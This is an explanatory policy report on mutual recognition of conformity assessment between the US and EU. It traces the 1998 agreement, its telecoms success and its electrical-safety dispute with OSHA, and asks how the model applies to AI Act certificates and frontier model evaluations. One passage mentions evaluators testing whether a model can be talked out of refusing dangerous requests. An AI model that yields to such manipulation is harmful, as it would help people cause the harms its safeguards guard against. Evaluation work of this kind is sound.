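# Could the US and EU accept each other's AI certificates and model evaluations?

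## What it means to accept another country's tests

Governments require many products to pass a check before sale. Conformity assessment is the general name for checking, by test, inspection, audit or certification, that a product or process meets stated requirements. An exported product often has to pass the importing country's check as well as the one at home. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is a treaty under which each side accepts checks done by the other side's assessment bodies. The United States and the European Union signed one in 1998 covering six product sectors, but only part of it works today.

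AI raises the separate questions of whether the US and EU could rely on each other's certificates and whether they could rely on each other's model tests. The EU requires conformity assessment for AI systems in certain sensitive uses, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic want to test the most capable AI models to learn what they can do.

### One radio device, two markets

A small wireless alarm made in Ohio for shops in Ohio and Lyon must meet both the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the US, and the EU's Radio Equipment Directive (RED). The directive requires the device to be safe, not to disturb other electrical equipment, and to use the radio spectrum without harmful interference. Some classes of device must also protect personal data or guard against fraud. According to ANCOM's *RED information sheet for economic operators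 2026* (2026), a guide from Romania's telecoms regulator, the maker has to show that the equipment conforms in every possible configuration.

Suppose first that no agreement exists. A US laboratory tests the alarm against American limits and a US certifier approves it. None of this counts in Europe, so the maker starts again there. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD working paper, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) quote a Mr Crosby of the equipment maker Lucent Technologies on what a foreign approval involves. The supplier gets permission to bring in sample units, sends support staff with them, and waits in one queue for the test and another for the certificate. Most suppliers cannot do this in many countries at once, so the delays add up, and some of these products do not stay on the market for long.

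Now suppose an agreement is in force, as one is for radio equipment today. The alarm still has to meet EU limits in laboratory tests, but the laboratory can be in Ohio. The maker takes the test reports and design documents to a US certifier that is a notified body, the EU's term for an organization that may certify products under EU law. EU member states designate most notified bodies, but the agreement allows American ones too. According to NIST's *Requirements & Application for U.S. Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2023), the notified body does no testing itself. Its staff examine the documents, write an evaluation report and issue a certificate, which the maker keeps on file to support its own declaration of conformity. The alarm can then go on sale in Lyon without any European body repeating the work.

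Only the European part of this replaces two tests with one, though people often describe all of it that way. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005) point out in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* that a firm selling in both markets still pays for testing under both sets of rules, even if one laboratory does it all, and may need separate production lines. The firm avoids the trip, the queue and the risk that a foreign body rejects the product over some small difference in method.

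Many radio devices need no outside certificate in the EU. The EU publishes references to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, and a maker who follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. If the alarm's maker follows them in full, it can choose whether to use a notified body. For requirements such as those on spectrum use and data protection, it must use one if no such standard exists or if it has applied the standard only in part.

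The Ohio certifier first needs accreditation, a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent, usually against standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal institute in the Commerce Department, lists two acceptable accreditors in *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*: the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation and the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Once accredited, the certifier applies to NIST, which submits its name to the European Commission, and EU member states have 60 days to object. The certifier can start work when its name appears in the EU's public database. NIST is the designating authority, the public body that approves, monitors and can suspend conformity assessment bodies on its territory. European bodies follow the same process in reverse,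 going through their national authority and the Commission to the FCC. The arrangement has also kept up with EU law. NIST's checklist for assessing certifiers on the directive's cybersecurity requirements dates from September 2025.

### Results, bodies and rules

The word "recognition" is often used for three kinds of acceptance. Accepting a result means treating a particular test report as good evidence, which a regulator can do without judging the laboratory's other work. Accepting a testing body means agreeing in advance to count whatever it certifies within a stated scope. Accepting the other side's rules as equivalent means letting in products that meet the exporter's law instead of the importer's.

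The Ohio example is about accepting bodies. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, each government recognises that named bodies are competent and know the importing country's requirements. Neither government changes a rule, and the 1998 treaty expressly excludes "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations" (NIST 1998).

Accepting another country's rules is much rarer. In the best-known case, the Cassis de Dijon judgment of 1979, the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur to protect consumers, because a label would have protected them well enough. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two places where countries recognise each other's product rules in general: the EU's internal market, and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both are backed by common institutions. In the EU, the Commission monitors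 compliance and a court issues rulings that bind the members. The US and the EU share no similar institutions.

Nicolaidis, a political scientist, and Shaffer, a law professor, describe mutual recognition as extraterritoriality by consent. Normally a state's law stops at its border, or the state extends it abroad on its own authority, as the US has done with sanctions and antitrust law. Under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), both states agree to the extension. For example, a private American company applies EU radio law in Ohio, and a US federal institute oversees it.

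Setting rules is separate from checking compliance with them, and the two types of mutual recognition agreement (MRA) differ in whether the rules themselves are aligned. In a traditional MRA, each side keeps its own rules, and a body in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules. In an enhanced MRA, the two sides have already aligned their rules or found them equivalent, so a single test can serve both markets. The EU's agreements with Japan, Australia and New Zealand are traditional, as is its 1998 agreement with the US. Its agreement with Switzerland is enhanced, and so is a separate agreement with the US on ship equipment, where both sides follow the rules of the International Maritime Organisation.

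The Commission drew this distinction in an August 2004 staff paper on its first agreements. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that the paper concluded the traditional type had proved unattainable. That was too sweeping, since the radio arrangement is a traditional one and still operates. But the EU has good reasons for its preference. Most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between rules, which a traditional MRA leaves in place. Correia de Brito and colleagues also observe that an MRA is feasible but not much needed in lightly regulated markets, where the maker's own declaration can be enough. In heavily regulated markets, such as medicines, regulators will not accept each other's checks until their rules and practices have moved much closer.

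### Six routes to accepting a foreign result

The OECD paper describes six ways to get a foreign result accepted, including a treaty. The figures below are from 2016, when the paper was published.

| Route | How it works | Merits and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (MRA) | Governments accept checks by each other's designated bodies | Access is automatic once the system works; costly to negotiate and maintain |
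| Agreements between testing bodies | Laboratories and certifiers accept each other's reports; a scheme for electrical goods had 57 members | Useful to business in global supply chains; creates no duty for governments |
| Agreements between accreditors | Accreditors accept each other's findings of competence through worldwide networks | Gives regulators a ready measure of competence; also creates no duty for governments |
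| Designation without a treaty | A government approves particular bodies abroad; Japan reported seven | Avoids the effort of a treaty; can look arbitrary to the bodies left out |
| Unilateral acceptance | A government decides by itself that foreign results are equivalent | Needs no negotiation; no data exist on how it has worked |
| Supplier's declaration of conformity | The maker states that the product meets the rules, without a mandatory outside certificate | Fast and open to all countries alike; depends on controls after sale |

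The routes overlap in practice. The treaty route in the Ohio example could not work without accreditors, and a maker who signs a supplier's declaration may still pay for a private certificate because customers want one. The supplier's declaration also takes many forms. An earlier OECD study listed 18 and gave a rough estimate of around 50 in total. A regulator can have adequate confidence in any of them only if something else discourages false declarations, such as inspections of goods already on sale, heavy penalties, or product liability that makes mistakes very expensive. A country's liability law therefore affects how much checking it needs before goods are sold.

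Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that, without a world enforcement agency, a country must either do all the checking itself or recognise the checks of others. The supplier's declaration weakens that claim somewhat, because a country can also drop the outside check for everyone, foreign and domestic. A government could admit foreign results through designation, unilateral acceptance or the supplier's declaration without waiting for a partner to sign, but it would get nothing for its own exporters in return.

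### What the WTO rules ask

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members' conformity assessments to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones and to be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that products conform. Members must base their procedures on international guides where these exist, with exceptions for national security and the protection of health, among others. When a manufacturer changes an approved product, the new check may go only as far as needed to determine whether there is still adequate confidence that it conforms.

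Article 6 requires members to accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", even where those procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. They may first want to consult about whether the foreign bodies are competent, and accreditation against international guides counts as evidence that they are. Members may also limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting government has designated. The article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and to let foreign bodies take part in their domestic procedures.

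This duty is weak because the importing government decides for itself whether it is satisfied, and if it is not, it need not accept anything. The articles also refer to products throughout, so there is some doubt about how far they cover a service such as an AI model that customers use over the internet. In March 2024 the WTO committee in charge of the agreement adopted guidelines to help regulators choose and design their checks. According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, a notice from the worldwide network of laboratory accreditors, the guidelines note the value of accreditation and of the accreditors' mutual arrangements. They do not turn the encouragement into an obligation.

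### The two AI cases

The first AI case is the certificate for a high-risk AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one. It is also normally high-risk if its use is on a list that includes biometrics, education and employment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, sets out who does the checking, as the law stood around March 2026. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses itself. For biometrics, the provider may do the same if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, and otherwise needs a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the existing procedure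 for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. A large share of high-risk systems therefore have no outside certificate for the US to recognise. Where a notified body is needed, the question is the same as in the Ohio example, and Article 39 of the Act allows foreign bodies to do the assessment under an agreement with the EU.

The second case is the evaluation of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act's nearest category is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or might try to talk it out of refusing a dangerous request. The test produces a finding, but often there is no agreed limit for passing or failing. An evaluator also can't cover every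 configuration, as the alarm's maker must, because users can type anything. The public bodies concerned are the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Office is the Commission unit that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. CAISI tests models and, like NIST, is in the Commerce Department. A third-party audit is broader than an evaluation. An outside body checks a developer's claims, practices and evidence, and may also run evaluations.

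### Questions to put to every case

Past agreements cover subjects as different as drug factories and sailing boats, but the answers to the same five questions largely explain which ones worked.

1. Whose rules does the tester apply? It may be the importer's, the exporter's or a common set. If it is the importer's, somebody in the exporting country has to learn foreign law and keep up with it.

2. Who vouches for the tester? The body that does the work is often private. Nicolaidis and Shaffer conclude that what counts even then is a commitment by the state, which needs some public authority able to keep it.

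3. Do both sides gain? Firms and laboratories at home can profit from a barrier that slows their foreign rivals. If exporters on one side already enter the other market easily, nobody there will press the government to carry the agreement out.

4. Did the regulator itself agree? Trade officials usually lead the negotiations, but the safety agency has to let in the goods and answer for any harm. An agency that sees its mission at risk can hold up an agreement long after the signing ceremony. On the other hand, an overstretched agency may welcome foreign help, because it frees inspectors for riskier work.

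5. How can either side withdraw its trust? Nicolaidis and Shaffer separate trust, which people place in particular counterparts, from confidence, which rests on knowledge of how the other system works and on continued monitoring. Rules and practices change after signature, so the knowledge goes out of date. Most MRAs allow a party to pull out altogether, which the two authors call the "nuclear option". Suspending a single testing body is a much smaller step, and a regulator who has that power risks less by agreeing in the first place.

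## How the 1998 US–EU agreement was negotiated and written

In the late 1980s the European Community (now the EU) set out to remove the remaining regulatory barriers between its members by the end of 1992. American firms and officials feared a "Fortress Europe", where European companies would trade freely with each other while American exporters faced the same obstacles as before. The US first tried to take part in writing the rules. *Mutual Recognition and Standard-Setting* (Egan 2000), a political study of the US–EU talks, reports that in 1989 the Commerce Secretary proposed that Americans have a seat in European standard-setting. The Europeans refused, and agreed only to exchange information about current projects with the American standards institute.

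Testing then became the main complaint. Only bodies in Europe could be notified bodies, so an American exporter who needed a European certificate had to get it from one of them. Some American laboratories signed subcontracts with European bodies to do the work in the United States, but this was cumbersome and did not rule out further checks.

The EU wanted to show that its single market was open. It also wanted easier access to the US, where European firms had to deal with many separate agencies and private testers. On 21 September 1992, its member governments authorised the Commission to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the EU also offered to negotiate with Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Canada. It would let an American body certify to European law only if the US government vouched for that body's competence, as member states did for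 their own bodies.

Earlier attempts at cooperation had achieved little. A 1990 memorandum on drug manufacturing between the Commission and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator of medicines and medical devices, led to no firm results. In 1994 the two sides proposed a pilot programme of regulatory cooperation, then dropped it because American agencies feared losing autonomy.

Much of the later pressure came from business. In 1995, around the time of a US–EU summit in Madrid, chief executives from both sides formed the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, whose motto was "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". Estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion. Some American firms also hoped the agreement would force US agencies they found slow and costly to reform, though the evidence for this is informal. Egan warns against giving business too much credit, since Commission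 officials told her in interviews that they looked at the Dialogue's recommendations but were not bound to follow them.

### From eleven sectors to six

The negotiators started with eleven sectors and ended with telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other equipment), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug manufacturing. The Americans wanted to reach agreements one sector at a time, but the Europeans wanted a single package in which each side's gains in some sectors would make up for its concessions in others.

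Who stood to gain differed by sector. Telecoms equipment made up about 23% of the American trade flow across five of the six sectors in 1995, but only about 12% of the European flow. For most electrical goods the EU already accepted the maker's own declaration, so American exporters had little to gain, while European exporters needed approval under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. For boats the reverse was true, because the EU required an outside certificate and the US Coast Guard let makers certify themselves. Correia de Brito and colleagues say that the EU brought several sectors into the talks in 1995 to balance the package, and that those sectors later failed.

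Negotiating sectors as a package also lets the hardest one hold up the rest. In autumn 1996 the talks stalled over medicines because the two sides could not agree on a definition of good manufacturing practice, the rules on how a factory must make and control its drugs. They never agreed on one, and the signed text prints two definitions one after the other, with a note that the parties "have agreed to revisit these concepts".

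By July 1997 the US and EU had agreed on all six sectors. At a congressional hearing that month, Philip Crane, chairman of the trade subcommittee, said the agreement would cover more than $50 billion of trade and had already removed barriers (House Committee on Ways and Means, *New Transatlantic Agenda*, 1998). Nobody had yet certified anything under it. The two sides formally concluded the agreement at their London summit in 1998.

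### How the regulators came to be bound

The Commerce Department led for the US, with help from the US Trade Representative, and the Commission's external relations department led for the EU. Neither US office inspected drug factories or approved electrical equipment. Several federal agencies did not want their procedures in a trade agreement, and the European negotiators underestimated how independent those agencies were.

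Egan attributes the FDA's change of position to pressure from Congress, not to a change of mind among the regulators. Republicans there were pushing to reform the agency, which they considered slow and overcautious. The FDA was also short of money and could save some by leaving foreign inspections to European inspectors. Business lobbyists got a clause on mutual recognition into the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, and the FDA says the Act required it to begin the process of accepting such agreements. Its remaining worry was the quality of inspection in countries that might join the EU later, which the negotiators addressed with joint training, exchanges of inspectors and a trial period.

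The United States as a whole promised to accept European results, but only after a successful trial. In the drug annex, the FDA co-chairs the committee that decides whether a European inspectorate is good enough, and that committee acts only by unanimous consent. The FDA therefore had to assess its European counterparts in good faith and as far as its resources allowed, but it did not have to find any of them equivalent. It also still answered to Congress, and Holston, an FDA deputy commissioner, testified before a House oversight subcommittee in October 1998 (*Testimony on the Agreement on Mutual Recognition*).

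### What the framework articles were for

*Implementing MRAs*, an analysis that draws on these negotiations, treats mutual recognition agreements as "insecure" contracts and examines how the parties can pre-empt problems in carrying them out. Each government was promising to rely on work done abroad by people it did not supervise. The framework of the European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* has 22 articles, and most of them make sense as safeguards against something that could go wrong. The purposes given here are inferred from the clauses, since the text seldom explains them.

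Two articles protect each side's rules. Article 4(3) excludes acceptance of the other side's standards, so an exporter could not argue that a product that met American limits also met European ones. This gave businesses much less than their motto called for. Article 15 keeps each government's right to set its own level of protection. It also lets a regulator ban, recall or withdraw a product that may be unsafe or may break the rules, even if the product has a certificate. The regulator must then inform the other side and give reasons within 15 days. Without this clause, a dangerous product might have stayed on sale while officials argued about the laboratory that tested it.

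Other articles cover the testing bodies' competence. Each designating authority must regularly audit its own bodies. When one side proposes a new body for the list, the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. An objection must rest on documented evidence that the body lacks technical competence or does not comply with the requirements, so a government cannot refuse a foreign laboratory merely to shield a domestic one. This protection is limited because the objecting government judges its own evidence, the body stays off the list in the meantime, and the article does not treat silence as consent.

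After signature, each side must normally give the other 60 days' notice of relevant changes in its law. If one side adds a new kind of check, the two must discuss bringing it under the agreement, so that neither can comply on the existing checks while adding others that the agreement doesn't cover. Under Article 19, one side's agreement with a third country does not bind the other, so if the EU has a separate agreement with Australia, the US does not have to accept Australian tests because of it.

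A Joint Committee, not a court or arbitrator, handles disputes. Each side has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. A party that has lost market access because the other side broke its obligations may suspend its own obligations under the annex in question. Either party may end the treaty or a single annex on six months' notice. If one annex ends, the parties must try to agree on how to keep the others, and if they cannot, the whole agreement ends. A party that drops the sectors it dislikes therefore risks losing the ones it wants to keep.

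### A laboratory in Lyon

For example, a laboratory in Lyon might want to certify cordless phones for the American market after the telecoms trial period has ended. The French economics ministry checks it against American requirements and the relevant ISO/IEC guides, then designates it. The EU sends the proposal to the US on 1 March, so the US has until 30 April to reply. In late April the US writes that it needs another 30 days to investigate a doubt about the laboratory's competence. The laboratory stays off the list until May, when the US is satisfied and confirms it. From then on, the FCC must accept its certificates without retesting the phones. If the doubt had proved justified, the Joint Committee could have had the laboratory checked, and the EU could have proposed it again afterwards.

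Two years later the FCC finds that some of the certified phones transmit outside their permitted band. It can take those phones off the market at once under Article 15. Suspending the laboratory is a separate process. On 3 June the US notifies the EU in writing, with reasons, that it contests the laboratory's competence and intends to suspend it. The laboratory gets prompt notice and a chance to rebut the charge or fix the fault.

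A sectoral committee of regulators from both sides has ten days to settle the matter. It fails, and on 13 June the case goes to the Joint Committee, which has another ten days. The Europeans think the fault lies with one batch of phones and vote against suspension. The committee needs unanimity, so it reaches no decision. On 23 June the US requests and gets the suspension, which the EU can't block.

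Certificates that the laboratory issued before 23 June remain valid unless the regulator decides otherwise, for example on safety grounds. The suspension lasts until both sides agree on the laboratory's future, so the EU can't end it by waiting. The US can't remove the laboratory from the list by itself. Permanent withdrawal has a separate procedure, with 60 days for a reply, and if the EU opposes it, the laboratory stays listed, though the suspension still stops new certificates.

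Twenty days is a short time for a laboratory to answer a technical objection, and the rule could be abused, but it lets a cautious regulator accept a foreign assessment body without being sure of it in advance.

### The annexes and their trial periods

If an annex conflicts with the framework, the annex prevails. The drafters used this rule to adapt the treaty to each regulator, so the trial periods varied from one to another.

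| Annex | Trial period | What the importing side accepts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Test reports and certificates, without further checks |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | The same |
| Electrical safety | None of its own | European bodies gain the status of US-recognised laboratories; American reports count if a European authority challenges a product |
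| Recreational boats | 18 months | Certificates of conformity |
| Drug manufacturing | 3 years | Factory inspection reports, which it will "normally" endorse |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Reports on makers' quality systems and on some products, which it will "normally" endorse |

The trial periods were meant to keep governments from having to rely on bodies they knew only from documents. In telecoms, the importing regulator would examine reports from the other side's bodies and make its own decision within six weeks. For medical devices, the two sides planned seminars, joint training and inspections with observers, followed by a joint assessment in the last six months. A body would pass by submitting enough adequate reports.

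The device annex also limited which products the bodies could evaluate. It listed hundreds, from examination gloves and mechanical wheelchairs to X-ray systems, and excluded the highest-risk devices unless both sides agreed to include them. The importing side made the final decision on whether to endorse each product report.

Public inspectorates, not private laboratories, examine drug factories, so the European Community and United States did not apply the framework's articles on designating, listing and suspending bodies to this annex. Instead, they made the annex depend on finding their regulatory systems equivalent. Equivalent meant comparable enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory had met the requirements, even if procedures differed. An appendix set out the criteria, including legal powers, staffing, safeguards against conflicts of interest and the ability to take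 bad products off the market. If the two sides could not agree about a contested inspectorate within 30 days, they would suspend it.

The electrical safety annex set no trial period, although Correia de Brito and colleagues report one of 24 months. Instead, the drafters linked it to the two telecoms-related annexes. Those could begin full operation only once a representative number of bodies had been accepted for electrical safety, and OSHA's consent to a European body would take effect only when that full operation began. OSHA also had to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews of laboratories. The link gave the EU some assurance that American telecoms firms would not get their benefits while OSHA was still rejecting European laboratories, but it also meant a dispute over electrical safety could delay telecoms, where the regulators had far less to disagree about.

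## Telecoms equipment and electrical safety after 1998

The agreement took effect on 1 December 1998, according to the European Commission's *Forslag til Rådets afgørelse om suspension af EU's forpligtelser* (2002), the Danish text of a proposal to suspend part of it. The annexes on telecoms equipment and electrical safety had the same basic design. Two years later the telecoms annex was in operation, but the electrical safety annex never came into operation.

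### Why the telecoms annexes worked

The annexes on telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility came into operation on 14 December 2000, two weeks after their 24-month trial period ended. Correia de Brito and colleagues report, from a 2002 article by Shaffer, that by June 2001 the US had designated 23 bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility, and the EU had designated about as many for electromagnetic compatibility. New bodies then joined the lists through short formal decisions, such as the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 15/2002* (2002), which added one that March.

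Shared standards made this easier. The telecoms equipment market was becoming global and relied increasingly on international standards, so a laboratory that tested phones for Europe already knew much of what it needed to test them for America. Manufacturers also wanted faster approvals, because many built products in several countries and a late approval in one place could delay the rest.

The FCC was willing too. In 1998 it began to let private bodies certify telecoms equipment in the US. American firms had pushed for the change, which followed the European model. This made it easier for the FCC to accept certificates from private companies in Europe.

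The safety risks were modest. A phone that transmits outside its band interferes with other users until the FCC takes it off the market, but it rarely injures anyone. The negotiators had also left the risk of electric shock to the electrical safety annex.

The telecoms annex also copes well with change. When either side changes its rules, the new rules apply under the annex on the same day as at home, and the European Community and United States undertook to update the text afterwards. A much later extension covered cybersecurity. The same clause lets a regulator become stricter. In May 2025 the FCC voted to bar from its approval programme any laboratory or certifier owned or controlled by a foreign adversary government or by a company on one of several US security lists. The order was aimed mainly at Chinese laboratories, but European authorities must designate bodies according to American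 rules, so a laboratory in Europe with such an owner should also fail, even if its staff are competent.

A less flattering explanation for the success is that the EU was reducing the need for outside certification. Around the time of signature, it relaxed its telecoms directive so that makers could use a supplier's declaration of conformity, and in 2004 it dropped compulsory outside certification for electromagnetic compatibility. American makers could then sell most such equipment in Europe without a notified body, so the half of the agreement covering exports to Europe lost much of its purpose. The EU's agreement with Canada on electromagnetic compatibility lost its purpose entirely, because Canada abolished outside certification in 2003 and the EU soon did the same.

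Large exporters also tend to stay with laboratories that already know their products, even when a treaty lets them use others. Correia de Brito and colleagues think the agreement matters most to new or occasional exporters, many of them small firms, and to anyone whose usual laboratory is overloaded. Governments rarely publish figures on how much firms use these agreements. The counts of 23 and 43 designated bodies therefore indicate how much testing the agreement could support, but are little evidence of how much took place.

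### Boats, and the one-fifth figure

The annex on recreational boats came into operation on 1 June 2000, when its 18-month trial ended. It should have helped American boatbuilders, who needed an outside certificate to sell in Europe, but the builders already had American laboratories that worked under subcontract to European notified bodies, and the builders saw no reason to change. Only Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a large American testing company, applied to become a designated body. UL must have lost interest, because a Commission newsletter of April 2012 listed no American bodies for boats.

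The EU then added emissions and noise limits to its boat directive. The boats annex and the American rules covered only safety, so an American body could no longer check everything that EU law required, and the annex has not operated since 2006. It had no clause like the one that kept the telecoms annex up to date. The Joint Committee could still have discussed the new requirements and added them, but the annex had so few users that nobody had much reason to press for this.

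In 2003, three of the six annexes were working: telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and boats. Correia de Brito and colleagues estimated that the agreement covered about a fifth of the trade it was first meant to help, based on 1995 trade in five sectors, excluding boats. The figure counts trade in products that could have used the agreement, whether or not exporters used it, and doesn't measure how much they saved. Actual use was probably well below a fifth, since many telecoms products soon needed no outside certificate in Europe.

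Most of the remaining trade was in drugs, medical devices and electrical goods. Electrical goods seem the easiest of the three, because a toaster is simpler than a medicine and both sides already had many competent laboratories.

### Two ways to keep electrical goods safe

The EU and the US check electrical goods at different points. In the EU, the Low Voltage Directive of 1973 covers most equipment that runs on between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current. The maker tests the product, or pays someone to test it, and signs a declaration. The maker must also keep a technical file for at least ten years after producing the last unit. National authorities inspect goods already on sale and can order a recall, ban a product or fine the company.

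In the US, OSHA regulates employers and does not directly control sales. Its rules require most electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), a private laboratory that OSHA has found competent. In practice, manufacturers need an NRTL's mark to sell to American offices and factories.

OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) describes how the programme works. A 1988 rule requires each laboratory to be able to do the tests, be independent of the makers, check that certified goods still conform, and have procedures for producing sound reports and handling complaints. The laboratory tests a sample of the product and then allows the maker to use the laboratory's mark. It then inspects every factory that makes the product, typically two to four times a year. OSHA audits each laboratory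 annually. A laboratory can accept test results from others, including the maker, if OSHA has approved the arrangement, but it remains responsible for the certificate.

European exporters thought the bargain was lopsided. An American company could sell a printer in Germany on its own declaration, while a German competitor had to pay an NRTL to certify its printer before an American office could use it. The annex would have let the German company use a European laboratory with NRTL status. American firms would have gained little, because American laboratories' reports would count only when a European authority challenged a product, which was the exception. Few American exporters therefore had reason to press OSHA to carry out the annex.

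### The dispute over the annex

OSHA's conduct differed from the treaty text more on some points than on others. The terms below come from the treaty, and the account of OSHA's conduct comes from Correia de Brito and colleagues.

| Issue | What the two sides agreed | What OSHA did |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to laboratories | OSHA "shall rely on" European authorities for on-site reviews | Insisted on making its own visits |
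| Completeness | Each proposal must include a full laboratory assessment under OSHA's procedures | Rejected a number of proposals as incomplete |
| Language | No rule on the language of proposals | Rejected proposals on grounds of language |
| Fees | Each side tries to keep fees in line with the service, and charges nothing for conformity assessment that the other side provides | Began charging a fee in October 2000, citing the cost of the process |

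OSHA's position on visits plainly conflicted with the text. The text supported its position on completeness, since the European authorities had promised full assessments under OSHA's own procedures. The fee is harder to judge. OSHA could reasonably charge for examining a proposal, but charging for a visit it had agreed to leave to others is difficult to defend.

The negotiators had not dealt with language, although the EU had eleven official languages at the time. Correia de Brito and colleagues think the European laboratories could easily have applied in English if both sides had been more cooperative. They also think a functioning committee of regulators could have settled the arguments over language and missing documents. The treaty provided for such a committee, but its members seem to have done little together.

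OSHA complained that the EU had passed on applications from 15 member states without significant review. If that was right, relying on European authorities would have meant relying on checks that nobody had properly made. OSHA also had to apply American law, which the annex left in place. The European Community and United States had firmly promised to rely on each other's reviews, but they agreed only that OSHA would "consider" the regulatory and legislative changes needed to support the agreement. It would have been better to settle those changes before signing.

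The EU's only strong leverage was the clause that tied the start of the telecoms annexes to progress on electrical safety. But the telecoms annexes started in December 2000 even though electrical safety had not, and after that the EU could no longer withhold anything that American telecoms firms wanted.

On 2 October 2002 the Commission proposed to suspend the annex, and the member governments agreed the following January. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), they complained that the US had not followed the agreed procedure for recognising European bodies and that the EU had lost market access as a result. They also argued that the US had failed to maintain authorities capable of carrying out the annex, citing OSHA's refusal to rely on European on-site reviews. The decision suspended all of the EU's obligations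 under the annex, although Correia de Brito and colleagues say that neither side ever suspended it.

The suspension probably did American exporters very little harm. They could still sell in Europe on their own declarations, but they lost the promise that Europe would accept American reports if one of its authorities challenged a product. Suspension could apply only to the annex in dispute, so it was a weak remedy when the other side had almost nothing to lose there. The EU could have ended the whole agreement, but it would have lost the telecoms annexes, which worked.

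### OSHA's answer on self-declaration

The Commission later asked OSHA to drop its laboratory requirement for low-risk electrical goods, rather than to accept European laboratories. A trade association had already made a similar request for computer equipment, and OSHA announced in April 2007 that it would take no action on that request. On the day the announcement appeared, President Bush and EU leaders signed a framework for closer economic ties that put electrical safety checks on the agenda.

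By 2008 OSHA's system was Europe's "No. 1 priority issue", according to *Is the safety of U.S. electrical products in danger?*, an article in the American trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer. In October 2008 OSHA (2008) asked the public for comments on the proposal, posing 45 questions. BUSINESSEUROPE (2009), the European employers' federation, welcomed the request and described American procedures for electrical products as burdensome and restrictive. OSHA received 74 replies and rejected the proposal in December 2010.

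OSHA refused because it lacked the evidence that American law requires for changing a safety rule. The agency must have substantial evidence that the new rule gives workers a high degree of protection. Commenters on both sides agreed that nobody in Europe or the US had data that could distinguish the safety record of goods with outside approval from that of goods without it. The Commission therefore could not prove that its system was as safe, and although OSHA could not prove that it was less safe, the existing rule stayed in place.

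OSHA did compare injury rates. In 2005, 510 American private-sector workers missed three or more days of work after contact with electric current from a machine, tool, appliance or light fitting, a rate of 0.46 per 100,000. In the EU, 1,584 workers missed more than three days because of an electrical problem due to equipment failure, a rate of 0.87 per 100,000. OSHA used the higher of two estimates of the European workforce, which lowered the European rate. But it admitted that the figures came from different kinds of reports, that the categories might not match, and that neither figure measured injuries from products that broke the rules, so the comparison is at most a reason for caution.

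The evidence from European shops was stronger. Authorities from 15 member states had examined 226 portable lamps, and 162 failed at least one technical requirement. Of those, 74 had serious hazards. When 20 member states studied 210 extension cords, only one in six met all the requirements, and the authorities judged about 58% unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or a recall.

Several commenters made the fair objection that the authorities had picked these products because they were known to be bad, so the results could not represent electrical goods in general. The Commission added that the products were cheap and technologically simple, and that it knew of no accidents from them. OSHA replied that an approval system has to deal with makers of cheap goods too, and that nobody had sent it a study showing low failure rates. It could also cite the Commission's staff, who had called the enforcement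 of EU product law unsatisfactory and accepted that a considerable number of non-compliant products reached the market.

Testing companies submitted their own figures. UL, which earns its money from certification, reported safety deficiencies in 63% of products across more than 25,000 investigations of equipment installed without outside certification, but it did not explain its method. The Commission argued that laboratory failures prove little, because manufacturers submit early versions to find faults and would fix the faults under either system. It had no data for this, and OSHA doubted that manufacturers with money at stake would be as thorough as an independent laboratory.

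The Commission said that the only electrical product to cause a death in the EU in ten years was a steam iron that an outside body had tested but that had changed during production. This suggested that outside testing did not guarantee safety. OSHA concluded from the same accident that somebody has to keep visiting the factory. For the same reason, it rejected a compromise from the American technology industry, under which a laboratory would still test each product but the maker would certify it, with no factory inspections afterwards.

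OSHA's other objections concerned its own powers and budget. Self-declaration works only if the authorities can find bad products and remove them. OSHA can penalise an employer, but it believed it had no power to recall, ban or seize goods, and no commenter made a legal case otherwise. It estimated that running such a system would cost about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for the laboratory programme and about $558 million for its entire budget. The estimate may be too high, since most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors for electrical goods. But having so few inspectors may also help to explain the problems with lamps and extension cords there.

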